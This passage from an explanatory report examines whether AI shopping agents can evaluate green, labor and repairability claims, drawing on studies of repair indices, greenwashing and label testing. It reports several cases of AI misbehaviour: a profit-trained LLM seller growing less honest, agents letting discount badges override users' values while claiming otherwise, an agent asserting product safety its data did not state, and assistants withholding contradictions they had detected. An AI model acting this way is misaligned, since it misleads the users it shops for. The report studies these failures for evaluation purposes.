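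The misleading messages did not get the sellers a better price. Buyers who knew less captured 58 to 70% of the gains from trade, depending on the model. They opened with low offers based on the price range they had, and the sellers conceded. A buyer has less protection against a claim about wages. The price range gave buyers a starting point that didn't depend on the seller's messages, but an agent that reads "living wage" may have no independent estimate of what the factory pays.

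The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a seller. Its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 points, although the training did not directly reward deception. Its selling price rose by 35 to 47% of the gains from trade, depending on the training method. With one method, the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the buyer.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closer to testing credence attributes. It simulates markets where an expert, such as a car mechanic, knows which service the customer needs and the customer cannot tell. If the mechanic earns more from a large repair than a small one, a careful customer should be wary when he recommends the large one. The AI customers ignored these profit margins and entered the market whenever prices were low enough, which left them open to exploitation. An AI shopper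 with the same habit would read "ethically made" without considering what the seller gains by writing it.

### How people respond to green claims

Professional buyers may be a demanding standard for an AI agent. For *An experimental study on the susceptibility of purchasing managers to greenwashing*, Khan and Hinterhuber (2025) surveyed 465 purchasing managers in the EU. One group saw a laptop, safety gloves and copy paper with unproven green claims, such as "100% carbon neutral" for the paper. The other group saw similar products with certificates, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's for the paper. Each manager saw only one version and stated how much more they would pay than the price of other products, from 0 to 40%.

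The average premium for the laptop was 17.0% with unproven claims and 15.6% with certificates. For the gloves it was 15.1% and 15.5%, and for the paper 15.0% and 12.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the published averages and standard deviations rule out, at 95% confidence, an advantage for certificates of more than about 2.5 percentage points on any of the three products. The study can't show how much the claims themselves were worth, because neither group saw a product without claims.

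The managers may have been able to spot greenwashing if asked. In a preliminary check, the researchers asked 211 managers whether products looked sustainable or greenwashed, and most judged correctly. In the main study, nobody asked them this, and the managers offered as much for products with unproven claims as for products with certificates. An AI agent could likewise recognize an unsupported claim when asked about it, but still rank the product higher when asked only to shop.

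An AI's own wording can also affect people, which matters while people still complete most purchases. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people, in which a language model's explanation of a recommendation mentioned a verified sustainability attribute. When the explanation only stated the attribute, people chose the sustainable option at the rate expected by chance. Describing the attribute's good consequences, or presenting the sustainable choice as a social norm, roughly doubled the odds of that choice. If a dishonest seller had made up the attribute, the same persuasive explanation would presumably also lead more people to choose the product.

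### Agents with instructions to care

The agents in ACES, ABxLab's main trials and the price-equivalent audit had no values to apply. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing value-driven agents. They gave agents short descriptions of a user's values or preferences and sent them to copies of shopping, travel and other websites. One value was universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator.

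Agents instructed to value universalism did look for signs of eco-friendly production or ethical labor and chose organic products. But they also accepted weak substitutes, such as treating a brand's durability as a sign of universalism. Discount and best-seller badges often overrode the user's values. GPT-4o finished tasks with such badges in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 5.9 for tasks without them. Some agents clicked on a discount and still justified the choice in terms of the user's values. The tasks with badges also differed in content, but the effect persisted after the researchers adjusted for task type.

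Cherep and colleagues found an even stronger response to stated preferences in a follow-up with six models. When the prompt said that the user highly values expert recommendations, the agents almost always bought the endorsed product, mostly regardless of price and rating. When the prompt said that the user doesn't trust experts, the endorsement lost nearly all its effect. If ethical preferences work the same way, an agent whose user mentions fair wages could buy almost any shirt whose listing mentions them. This would make q₁ very large for sellers who add the phrase, including those who pay their workers nothing extra.

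Agents sometimes claim more than the product data states. In one example from *Shopping Companion* (2026), a user with a toddler and a cat wanted an eco-friendly lizard repellent. The agent recommended a device as ultrasonic and "100% safe for humans and pets", although the product data it had opened mentioned neither property. It had inferred both from the product's title. A seller could exploit this with a suggestive title that makes no specific false statement.

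### A test of ethical claims

No published experiment appears to measure how 2026 models respond to true and false claims about the environment, labor or repairability when a user has told them to care about these issues. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave agents values but did not vary whether the claims were true. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines a related question, whether language models still make ecologically sound decisions under pressure.

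Price-equivalent auditing could fill the gap with a few changes. Researchers would start with two matched $40 shirts and add "Sewn in a factory that pays a living wage" to one listing. Other runs would test a claim about recycled polyester or a phone maker's promise of seven years of spare parts. Across runs, the user's request would leave out ethics, mention it in passing or make it a priority.

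The agent would also have access to a small set of web pages, controlled by the researchers, that support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it. The listing would be the same in all three cases, so the agent could tell them apart only by checking. Combining three claims, three requests and three states of the evidence gives 27 conditions. At Buecheler and colleagues' 1,152 trials per condition, the test would take 31,104 trials per model, about a quarter of the number they ran. It would need price premiums well above 26%, because an agent that treats a preference as all-or-nothing might accept a very high price.

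The main result would be the difference between the price-equivalents of supported and contradicted claims. An agent that checks well would pay extra for supported claims and nothing extra for contradicted ones. If an agent paid 20% extra for both, a user who asked for fair wages would lose $8 on every falsely labeled $40 shirt. The correct premium is harder to set when there is no evidence either way, and it need not be zero. In the earlier example, where half of the living-wage claims were true, a claim was worth $1.50, or 3.75% of the price of a $40 shirt.

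The researchers should also record which pages the agent opens and what it tells the user, so they can distinguish an agent that never looked for a contradiction from one that found it but did not disclose it. The second kind may already exist, since Digital Citizen's *Study Claims Amazon and Walmart AI Assistants Fail to Warn Shoppers* describes assistants that could detect contradictory "Made in USA" claims but did not consistently disclose them.

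## Can self-declared repairability scores be trusted?

Some governments require a standard repairability score for phones and some other electronics so that buyers can check sellers' claims against it. But manufacturers calculate the scores themselves, so a score is still a seller-reported attribute, even on an official label.

A phone that is hard to repair can get a good score because its manufacturer entered higher marks than the rules allow, or because the rules themselves are too lenient. Outsiders often can't tell which, because they can't see the evidence behind the marks.

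### How manufacturers calculate the scores

France introduced its repairability index in January 2021 for smartphones, laptops, televisions, front-loading washing machines and electric lawnmowers. Manufacturers score their own products on a standard grid from the environment ministry, according to *The French repairability index* by HOP, a French association that campaigns against planned obsolescence. The grid has five criteria worth up to 20 points each: repair documentation, ease of disassembly, availability of spare parts, price of spare parts, and a criterion specific to the type of product. Dividing the total by 10 gives a score out of 10.

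Manufacturers must publish the score and the parameters behind it online, and send them within 15 days to anyone who asks, according to DGCCRF's *Une information sur les performances énergétiques et sur la réparabilité des équipements* (2022), a press release from the French consumer-protection authority. But a year into the scheme, HOP's *Synthèse du rapport* reported that manufacturers had to publish only a summary of their marks for the main criteria. A shopper could learn that a phone got 16 out of 20 for spare parts, but not how long the manufacturer had promised to sell them.

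The EU's version has applied to smartphones and tablets since June 20, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1669* (2023) sets out six marks from 1 to 5, which the supplier combines into an index R:

R = 0.25 × disassembly + 0.15 × (fasteners + tools + spare parts + updates + information)

A product needs an index of at least 4.00 for class A, 3.35 for class B, 2.55 for class C and 1.75 for class D. Anything lower is class E. The table shows what earns the highest and lowest marks, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

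| Criterion | Weight | Mark of 5 | Mark of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disassembly | 25% | At most 2 steps to remove a part | More than 15 steps |
| Fasteners | 15% | Reusable | Removable, but neither reusable nor supplied with the new part |
| Tools | 15% | None needed | Tools that the owner has to buy, beyond basic ones |
| Spare parts | 15% | All main parts on sale to users | Only the display on sale to users, the rest to professional repairers |
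| Software updates | 15% | At least 7 years | 5 years |
| Repair information | 15% | Free to the public, except circuit-board diagrams | For professional repairers, at a reasonable fee |

The first three marks are weighted averages over parts such as the cameras and the charging port. In an ordinary phone, the battery and the display count for 30% each. If a new part works fully only after the manufacturer remotely approves its serial number, that approval counts as five extra steps. The index does not include the price of spare parts, but the Commission must consider adding it in a review due by September 2027.

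The manufacturer or importer enters the results in EPREL, the EU registry that Google's certification field points to. Anyone can see the six marks there, next to links that should lead to spare parts, repair instructions and parts prices. The supplier must also upload the disassembly steps and the full calculation, but doesn't have to make them public. In online shops, the small version of the label next to the price shows only the energy class, so an agent can't use it to judge repairability.

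### How promises lift a phone to class A

Disassembly, fasteners and tools make up 55% of the index, and anyone who takes a phone apart can check them. The other 45% depends on what the manufacturer promises to sell, update and publish.

The Oukitel WP35 Pro, an Android phone, shows how much the promises matter. EPREL's *Karta informacyjna produktu*, the Polish version of its registry sheet, lists marks of 3.65 for disassembly, 3.65 for fasteners and 2.65 for tools, with a perfect 5 for spare parts, updates and repair information. The index is therefore

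0.25 × 3.65 + 0.15 × (3.65 + 2.65 + 5 + 5 + 5) ≈ 4.11

The sheet gives the phone's repairability index as 4.10, which is class A, but the fields for links to spare parts, repair instructions and prices are blank. If the phone deserved only a 1 for repair information, its index would fall by 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, to 3.51, putting the phone in class B. If it also deserved only a 1 for spare parts, its index would be 2.91, which is class C. The sheet also classifies the battery as not user-replaceable, so a phone can be in class A even if its owner can't change the battery at home.

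EPREL's *Product Information Sheet* for an iPhone from September 2025 (model A3526) gives a repairability index of 3.04, class C. The Oukitel leads by 1.07 points, but only 0.32 points come from its physical design. Another 0.15 comes from selling more parts to users, and 0.60 from guaranteeing seven years of updates instead of five. The updates score depends on the guarantee, not the manufacturer's record. Apple's *EU Energy Label for iPhone and iPad* (2025) says the company released an update in March 2025 for a phone introduced in 2015, but this earns the new iPhone no points.

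Good promises can offset bad design in the score, and vice versa. A phone with the lowest marks for design and the highest for promises would score 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.80, while one with the best design and the weakest promises would score 3.20. Both would be in class C. Separate ecodesign rules should keep phones this extreme off the market. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2006* (2025), which corrects those rules, requires suppliers to deliver spare parts within five working days during the first five years, whatever the phone's score.

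### A year of registry records

In 2026, the repair company iFixit and the campaign group Right to Repair Europe reviewed 2,334 EPREL records of smartphone models from the label's first year to check whether suppliers had filled in the links behind their marks. Thomas Opsomer, iFixit's EU policy spokesperson, published the results.

| What the record offered | Share of records |
|---|---|
| A site with readily findable repair instructions or parts prices | About 18% |
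| Nothing (blank fields) | About 50% |
| A product or support page with neither instructions nor usable prices | 19% |
| A useless reference, such as "see manual" | 8% |
| A link to the marketplaces Temu or AliExpress | About 5% |

Some suppliers without a usable link still gave themselves a perfect mark for repair information and reached class A. Opsomer gives two examples, the Oukitel and a tablet. He doesn't report how many class A products had this problem.

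Both organizations campaign for stronger repair rules, and iFixit sells parts and tools, so they had a reason to look for failures. Whether information is "readily findable" is also partly a matter of judgment. But it takes little judgment to tell that a field is blank, and anyone can repeat the count in the public registry.

A blank field breaks the rules, but it doesn't prove that the score is false. The manual may be online elsewhere, and the reviewers did not recalculate any scores. Opsomer concludes that no authority had checked the data, because software could have found the blank fields automatically. He attributes this to too few staff at the responsible national agencies.

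The share of records also differs from the share of phones sold, because an obscure brand with 20 models counts 20 times as much as one bestseller. BEUC's *Repairing the Market* (2026), a check by European consumer organizations, covered the most common brands in six countries. Its sample was small and not representative. Most manufacturers provided repair manuals for their newer phones, and spare parts were becoming easier to get, although some screens and batteries were out of stock. The two results are compatible if the worst gaps are among less popular brands, but neither study tested this.

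Big brands' records also have gaps. The reviewers checked 5,159 records of tumble dryers, which have similar rules. Only 2% had empty or broken links, so an agent that checked only whether a link worked would have passed almost all of them. But 55% did not lead to the required information. Some links went to a brand's general website, and others to pages that required a login or the appliance's serial number.

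### What happened when HOP recalculated French scores

Someone has to recalculate a score to find out whether it is false. A year after the French index began, HOP did this for three smartphones, two laptops and a television. Five of the six products scored lower than their manufacturers had declared, three of them by 1.3 to 1.5 points out of 10. Several manufacturers had overstated the availability of spare parts.

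Six products are too few to show how common inflated scores are. If honest mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower a score, at least five of six scores would be too high about 11% of the time. HOP also found that unclear wording in the grid could explain some of the differences. A manufacturer that reads every unclear rule in its own favor will publish an inflated score without making up any data.

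HOP also criticized the scoring system because a good mark on one criterion can offset a terrible mark on another. A product with no points for spare parts could still score 8 out of 10. The Vivo Y21s smartphone scored 7 although Vivo sold no spare parts for it. Two Apple devices and a Samsung phone scored above 6 even though glued or soldered parts made some faults impossible to repair.

Most French scores are also close together. In *Indice de réparabilité et son évolution*, the legislator Loïc Prud'homme cited a study by the state environment agency ADEME in which most were between 6 and 8. HOP looked at more than 2,000 scores and found few below 4. This pattern could mean that most of these products are easy to repair, that the criteria are lenient, or that the marks are inflated. The government replied to Prud'homme that its own analysis had shown the index does distinguish between products.

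When scores are this close, errors of the size HOP found can reverse a ranking. Suppose one laptop deserves a 6.0 and its manufacturer declares 7.4, while a competitor accurately declares 6.6. An agent that sorts by score would pick the less repairable laptop.

Official inspections provide little evidence about false scores. In 2021, the DGCCRF inspected 329 businesses and found violations at 63% of them, but this figure covers energy labels as well as the repairability index. The most common energy-label problem was a missing or faulty label or information sheet. For the index, 52% of the distributors inspected had violations, but the DGCCRF's press release doesn't break this down by type and mentions no false scores. The DGCCRF could not yet issue fines for the index, so it sent reminders of the rules.

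Since 2022, a company has risked a fine of up to €15,000. A manufacturer that earns €20 per phone would recover that with 750 extra sales, so the fine alone won't deter a large seller. *Lettre de la Consommation* (2026), the newsletter of the law firm Simon Associés, reports that the DGCCRF has begun a new round of inspections. A wrongly calculated index can lead to a fine, and the authority is inviting businesses to report and correct their own errors first.

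### Why Apple lowered its own grades

Manufacturers sometimes declare a lower grade than they could justify. When the EU label took effect, Apple declared an energy class of B for all its iPhones, although it had calculated an A. It also lowered its grades for drop resistance, but not for repairability. Apple said the test rules were ambiguous and it wanted to reduce the risk that an independent laboratory would find a lower grade than the one on the label.

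The energy test runs a phone on a simulated mobile network until the battery is empty. One simulator setting makes the phone transmit continuously while connected, even when it has nothing to send. The regulation doesn't mention this setting. Apple turned it off because real networks don't work that way, but some laboratories leave it on, which can lower the result by about one letter grade.

The drop test is even less precise. Phones fall onto a steel plate backed by hardwood, but the rules don't specify the type of wood, and both soft balsa and dense ipe count as hardwoods. The test also uses only five phones. Apple asked three outside laboratories to repeat its drop tests with no guidance except the regulation. In one case, their results differed by three letter grades, which is the full range for ordinary phones (A to D).

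Apple benefits from this account, which lets it tell customers that its phones deserve better grades than they have, and it paid for the outside tests. But it published its test settings so that others can repeat the work, and its caution fits the break-even condition, since a famous brand has a lot to lose. A seller that nobody is likely to test can resolve every ambiguity in its own favor, and may then get a better grade than a more cautious seller for an equally good phone.

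Even changes in one company's grades are hard to interpret. The iPhone from September 2025 has an A for energy and a B for drops, while the EPREL sheet for an earlier model (A3409) lists a B and a C. Apple had said it would reconsider its downgrades with each launch. The grades alone don't show whether the newer phone is better or Apple has become less cautious.

Ambiguous measurements matter less for the repairability index. Suppliers count disassembly steps from their own repair instructions, so they have some discretion over the count. But if a battery takes six steps to remove instead of five, its mark drops from 4 to 3 and the index falls by 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Lowering the mark for repair information by one level, from 5 to 3, reduces the index by 0.30.

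### What an agent can learn from a score

The six marks are more useful to an agent than the class is, because the agent can check them in different ways. It can check the design marks against a published teardown, and open the links to see whether the manual exists and which parts are for sale. But nobody can yet check whether a manufacturer will provide updates in year seven.

When evidence is missing, the agent can calculate a range of scores by keeping the marks it accepts and letting the others vary from 1 to 5. Suppose it accepts the Oukitel's marks for design and updates but finds nothing about spare parts or repair information. The index could then be between 2.91 and 4.11. The iPhone's 3.04 is inside that range, so even if the iPhone's own marks are accurate, the agent can't tell which phone is more repairable, although their labels are two classes apart. The agent should not treat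 the lower figure as proof of dishonesty, since the supplier may have left the fields blank by mistake.

More evidence doesn't help if the criteria leave out what the user cares about. BEUC found that a new display for one high-end phone cost more than €400, about 30% of the phone's original price, while one for a mid-range phone cost about €56, or 10%. It cites research that people generally repair a product only if the repair costs no more than 20 to 30% of the purchase price. The EU index treats both displays alike. If a user wants a phone that is affordable to repair, the agent also has to look up the price of the parts.

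False marks are the hardest problem to detect from the registry, because a dishonest supplier can enter consistent numbers and working links. Official tests can also miss exaggerations, because authorities accept an index up to 4% lower than the declared one. A phone whose true index is 3.84 (class B) can therefore pass with a declared 4.00 (class A). The regulation forbids suppliers to use this margin to improve their scores, but a test result within the margin can't show that they did.

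Even an unverified score is more useful than the words "easy to repair" in a product description, because it commits the supplier to specific claims, such as a promise of seven years of updates, that a customer or regulator can later prove false. How much this deters lying depends on the consequences. Opsomer notes that it is unclear what compensation buyers could claim if a phone with a good score turned out to be unrepairable.

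## How often are environmental claims and labels wrong?

Nobody has measured what share of all environmental claims is false. Surveys of product listings mostly record whether sellers explain and document their claims. Laboratories can test whether a claim is true, but only for attributes they can measure, such as electricity use. In a large British survey, 84% of products with green claims failed at least one check, while all 50 washing machines in a European laboratory test met the energy class on their labels.

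### What two surveys counted

Each year, the European Commission and national consumer authorities search websites for breaches of consumer law. In November 2020 they looked for misleading green claims, mostly in online stores, according to the newspaper Dawn. After a first screening, they took a closer look at 344 claims that seemed dubious. The European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021) reports that the authorities had reason to believe 42% of these claims were exaggerated, false or deceptive. In 37% of cases the seller used vague words such as "eco-friendly", and in 59% it gave no easily accessible evidence.

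This does not mean that 42% of green claims are false, because the authorities chose claims that already looked suspicious. If d is the share of all claims that seemed dubious, and f is the share of the remaining claims that are false, then the false share of all claims is

0.42d + f(1 − d)

If 10% of claims seemed dubious and all the others were true, only 4.2% of claims would be false. If 20% of the others were also false, the total would be 22%. The press release gives neither the share of claims that seemed dubious (d) nor the share of the others that were false (f), and its headline, "half of green claims lack evidence", doesn't mention how the authorities chose the claims. The 42% is also only the share of dubious claims that the authorities suspected were false, since they had not yet contacted the companies.

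There is no reason to assume f is zero. A seller who invents an exact figure for recycled content looks more credible than one who writes "eco-friendly", so a search for suspicious claims can miss sellers who lie more carefully.

For *How green are green claims?* (2025), a team at the British consumer organization Which? collected a broader sample of 20,000 listings from 32 websites. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 8,800, of which 22% contained a green claim. The team then chose 1,000 products with green claims, matching the mix of categories to British consumer spending. It used GPT-4o to run each description through up to 24 checks based on the Green Claims Code, which is official British guidance.

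Only 16% of the products passed every check that applied to them. A vague term such as "sustainable" appeared in 556 descriptions, and 487 of those did not explain or support it. Another 569 descriptions gave no evidence for their claims, and 549 of these did not link or refer to evidence elsewhere.

None of the checks tested whether a claim was true, because neither GPT-4o nor a human reader could tell from the description. An honest company could therefore fail because its listing was too terse. Organic tomatoes on the grocery site Ocado passed because the listing named the certifier and gave its number, but a dishonest seller could also have passed by making up a plausible reference.

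The researchers also had to correct for GPT-4o's mistakes. They dropped two further checks that the model applied too strictly, and left out the Code's rule against hiding important information because the model could not reliably identify what was missing. The websites belonged to well-known retailers and brands, so the results provide little evidence about small marketplace traders.

### Vague claims and false claims

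A claim is false if the facts contradict it. *Exploration des frontières du greenwashing* (de Guerpel, 2025) gives the example of Volvic, which in 2011 advertised some of its water bottles as made from plastic "of plant origin" when only 20% of the bottle was plant-based. By contrast, Which? found a toy bean bag whose filling was described as "environmentally friendly". No measurement could refute this claim, because it sets no standard for the filling to meet.

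Other claims are specific but lack support. The mattress maker Jay-Be wrote that its recycled fiber had kept more than 65 million plastic bottles out of the oceans or landfill. In Which?'s companion article, *Green claims*, Jay-Be said it could prove that it had recycled over 200 million bottles, but not that they would otherwise have become waste.

A claim can also be accurate for only a small part of a product's footprint. Harringtons called itself the UK's first "carbon negative" pet food manufacturer, but it counted only its factory, offices and employees and left out its suppliers, whose emissions are far greater. A shopper or an agent could detect this omission only by opening the company's impact report.

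An agent can look for missing details, such as what share of the plastic is plant-based or how much suppliers emit, but it can only ignore a vague claim like "environmentally friendly". Counting all such claims as "greenwashing" produces a large total that doesn't measure how often specific claims are wrong.

### Refrigerators that barely qualify

Labels with a defined standard avoid vagueness, but companies can design products around the standard. ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), is a well-studied case. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) compared the reported electricity use of refrigerators on the US market with the federal maximum for each model. To earn the label, a refrigerator had to use at least 10% less than that maximum. The EPA raised the threshold to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008.

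Refrigerator models clustered at two levels of energy use, the federal maximum and the ENERGY STAR threshold. Few used much less energy than the threshold unless the EPA had announced a stricter one. The label let companies charge about 1 to 6% more, so a manufacturer had a good reason to improve a refrigerator's savings from 19% to 20%, but not from 20% to 30%. Houde notes in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a pass-or-fail label may crowd out higher-quality products in this way.

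A refrigerator at the threshold is correctly labeled if its reported consumption is accurate, so bunching is not itself misreporting. The label also seems to have led to real improvement. The EPA usually announced a new threshold a year ahead, and manufacturers responded by introducing models that met it and withdrawing those that lost the label.

The formula behind the label matters more to a user who cares about total electricity use. The federal maximum depends on the refrigerator's size, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker. Suppose the maximum is 700 kWh a year for a large model and 400 kWh for a small one. A large model that uses 560 kWh earns the label, but a small one that uses 400 kWh doesn't. An agent that filters for labeled products would pick the refrigerator that uses 160 kWh more a year, even though both manufacturers told the truth.

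### Performance tuned to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emission tests because their software detected the test. It monitored signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its emission controls fully when these matched the official test and cut them back on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2016 it agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion. The EU began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017.

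The researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the same emissions as the official laboratory test, but under conditions that the software did not recognize. Repeating the official test would not have worked, because the cars really were clean during it.

Appliances can also use less energy in a test than at home. BusinessGreen's *Domestic appliances guzzle far more energy than advertised* describes an EU survey in which one television used 47% more energy in real-world viewing. The official test video may be less demanding than ordinary programs, so this difference alone does not show cheating. But GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, cites earlier findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests.

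### Fictitious products and misused certificates

GAO investigators tested whether companies could get the ENERGY STAR label for products that did not exist. Starting in June 2009, they set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes, then applied for certification of 20 such products. The program approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

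One approved product was described in its application as a gas-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had checked the efficiency figures, and EPA officials said probably nobody had read the description. Another was a room air cleaner, shown on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The ENERGY STAR program questioned a dehumidifier that was 20% more efficient than any on its list, but it accepted an email in which the fake manufacturer confirmed its own number. Real companies tried to order power adapters from one of the fake firms because they had found it on the program's website.

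The program required independent evidence for only four of the 20 products. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after learning from the designated testing institute that it had never tested the fan, and they rejected a light bulb after a similar check. For the air cleaner, they accepted the applicant's word that it met a safety standard, without asking the laboratory. The fourth product, a string of lights with test results from a made-up laboratory, was one of those that received no decision. Requiring a document was not enough, but the check worked when officials contacted the organization that had supposedly issued it.

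ENERGY STAR ended automated approval in April 2010 and began requiring laboratory reports, according to the magazine Architect. AHAM, the US appliance makers' association, says that since January 2011 every labeled product has had to belong to an independent verification program. A product can now carry the label only after one of more than 20 recognized certification bodies has certified its data.

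GAO showed that false products could easily get the label, but it did not measure how many had. Earlier tests of real products had found few problems. EPA (2007) reported three failures among 172 models, and Architect cites a government audit in which 98% of labeled household appliances complied. Established refrigerator manufacturers already had to measure each model's energy consumption for a separate, mandatory US label, and competitors could test their products and complain. Such complaints led to a dispute with LG over its test methods, and the government ordered LG to remove the voluntary label from some of its refrigerators. Unknown sellers, like GAO's fake companies, have no established brand to lose, so the 98% compliance rate is a poor guide to how they would behave.

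A genuine certificate can also hide fraud if the seller uses it for the wrong goods. Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer in Missouri, had organic certification for some of his fields. From 2010 to 2017, he sold non-organic grain as organic grain from those fields. He sold more than $142 million of grain in those years, most of it fraudulently. Farmers fed much of the grain to animals whose meat and eggs were sold as organic, so these farmers made false claims without knowing it. In 2019 a federal court sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison.

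A buyer who looked up Constant's certificate would have found a valid one. Comparing the amount he sold with the amount his certified land could produce could have exposed him. For example, if 1,000 certified acres yield 40 bushels each, a farmer who claims to have grown 200,000 bushels on them must have got at least 160,000 elsewhere. Since March 2024, US organic rules have required inspectors to make this kind of comparison and more of the traders between farm and shop to be certified.

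### What laboratories found when they tested labels

For the European project ATLETE II, six laboratories tested 50 washing machine models. Stamminger and Schmitz report in *Laboratory qualification for verification procedures* that a notary selected the models based on the companies' market share and the products' availability. The results are therefore a better guide to ordinary purchases than results from testing only suspicious products would be.

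| Requirement | Share of models that complied |
|---|---|
| Energy class and energy consumption as declared | 100% |
| Washing, spinning and other performance as declared | 92% |
| Product information available in the proper format | 84% |
| Standard program marked on the machine | 64% |
| Required information in the instruction booklet | 38% |
| All requirements together | 30% |

Every label in this table was right about energy, but 70% of the machines broke the rules, mostly because of faulty paperwork.

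A machine could also use up to 10% more energy than declared and still pass. If the first unit of a model fell outside a tolerance, as happened with four models, the laboratory tested three more units. For 16 of the 62 units tested, at least one laboratory measurement varied unusually widely between runs, and Stamminger and Schmitz advise authorities to be careful even with results from qualified laboratories.

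In the United States, 1,218 models completed ENERGY STAR re-tests in 2023. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports a compliance rate of 94%, with 74 models disqualified. Lighting products accounted for 45 of the disqualifications but only 132 of the models tested, a rate of about a third. The other 1,086 models had 29 disqualifications, or about 3%. These rates are rough because some models disqualified in 2023 had failed in an earlier year.

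The bulb failures were also concentrated in certain factories. Several brands can sell bulbs from the same manufacturer, so the EPA now watches brands more closely if their bulbs come from manufacturers with many disqualifications. An agent that judged a bulb only by its brand would miss this pattern.

The 94% comes from a sample that is only partly random. AHAM's program tests 10% of each participating company's basic models. Government agencies can request particular models, and AHAM picks the rest at random. If agencies request models they suspect, the tests will overstate how often labels are wrong.

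This effect is stronger in much European enforcement. In the joint project EEPLIANT3, authorities found faults in the documents or labeling of 46 of 96 water heaters. All 81 online shops failed a first check, and 51 failed again at the second. PROSAFE, which issued the project's final press release, warned that authorities had mostly targeted suspicious products, so the results do not describe the whole market. BusinessGreen's *Household appliances accused of breaching energy efficiency standards* reports that 18 of 100 products in another European study broke energy-use or labeling rules.

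Energy labels on large appliances are usually accurate to within the permitted tolerance. This record does not carry over to claims that nobody tests, and laboratories can test only a small fraction of labeled products. The EU registry EPREL holds about two million models, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), so testing 1,000 models a year would cover 0.05% of them.

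### Does unverifiable wording sell?

Sellers have less reason to seek a tested label if claims that nobody can check sell just as well. *Unverifiable Green Signals and Consumer Response in E-Commerce* (2025) analyzed 337 listings for electricity savers and battery rejuvenators, collected in November 2023, mostly from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Pinduoduo. Sellers of these devices often promise large savings without credible evidence. The study compared monthly sales with the number of vague phrases such as "green technology", trust cues such as "military-grade", and technical functions in each description, adjusting for price and marketplace.

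Each additional vague phrase was associated with sales about 2.3 times as high (an increase of 0.84 in the natural log of sales), and each additional function with sales 1.9 times as high. Trust cues were associated with higher sales on Taobao and lower sales on Pinduoduo, although the Pinduoduo result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the words. If each vague phrase multiplied sales by 2.3, three more phrases would multiply them by 12, which seems unlikely. Sellers chose their own wording, and those who write longer descriptions may also have better photographs, more advertising or older shops with more reviews. The researchers tried to separate these influences from the effect of the trust cues with a statistical technique that uses typical warranty lengths, but warranty lengths were too weakly linked to the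 trust cues to give a reliable answer.

The paper is also inconsistent about which wording works. Its main results favor vague phrases and long lists of functions, but its conclusion says trust cues are particularly effective. A further comparison of similar listings supports that conclusion, with sales about 2.3 times as high for listings with trust cues.

The earlier experiment avoids one of these problems because the researchers decided which wording each purchasing manager saw. The managers offered about as much for unproven green claims as for certificates. Together, the two studies make it plausible that unverifiable wording increases sales, but neither gives a usable estimate of the increase.

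### What made labels easy or hard to game

Washing machine labels were hard to fake because anyone can buy a machine and measure it, and one test covers the whole model. Organic grain has neither advantage, since two truckloads can look identical and testing one doesn't show how a farmer grew the other.

Even when an attribute can be measured, companies have an incentive to prepare for a predictable test. Varying the conditions makes this harder, but it also makes results less comparable and leaves honest companies less sure what they must achieve. Authorities can keep the standard test for the label and use a different one to look for cheating, like the road tests for cars.

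Sellers gain the most from a small exaggeration when a label is pass-or-fail and their product is near the threshold. Publishing the product's energy consumption gives them less reason to exaggerate, if buyers use the figure. People often prefer the simple label, but an agent can compare kilowatt-hours as easily as letter grades.

Identity checks target a different kind of fraud, in which the applicant is fake. The EU now requires suppliers to verify their identity electronically for the EPREL registry, which would have hindered GAO's fake manufacturers. A real company could still enter a false number, but authorities would know whom to penalize.

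The energy labels also benefited from competitors who had the equipment to test each other's products and a reason to complain. A rival cannot check a "living wage" claim by buying the shirt, so someone has to visit the factory to get evidence.

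## What do factory audits reveal about working conditions?

Factory audits catch visible hazards, such as a missing fire extinguisher, more reliably than they catch underpayment, forced overtime or threats. Auditors can see whether an extinguisher is there, but they depend on the factory's own records for pay and hours, and on workers who may lose their jobs for speaking up. Brands still use audits to support broad claims about fair treatment.

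### From the order to the certificate

A clothing brand usually initiates a factory audit. It can send its own inspectors, hire an audit firm or require the supplier to earn a certificate, according to *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, a US nonprofit that investigates supply chains. Canning notes in *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) that the supplier often pays even if the brand demands the audit. Factory owners in Bangladesh say each audit costs $2,000 to $8,000, according to *The Audit Charade*, an analysis by the German women's rights group FEMNET.

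Auditors may spend only a day or two on site. Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, describes the routine for SA8000, a demanding standard from the New York organization Social Accountability International. The auditors tour the factory in the morning. After lunch they read attendance sheets, wage slips, overtime records, proof of age and records of fire-safety training, and in the afternoon they interview workers, mostly inside the factory. A larger workforce requires more days of auditing, so undercounting the workers shortens the inspection.

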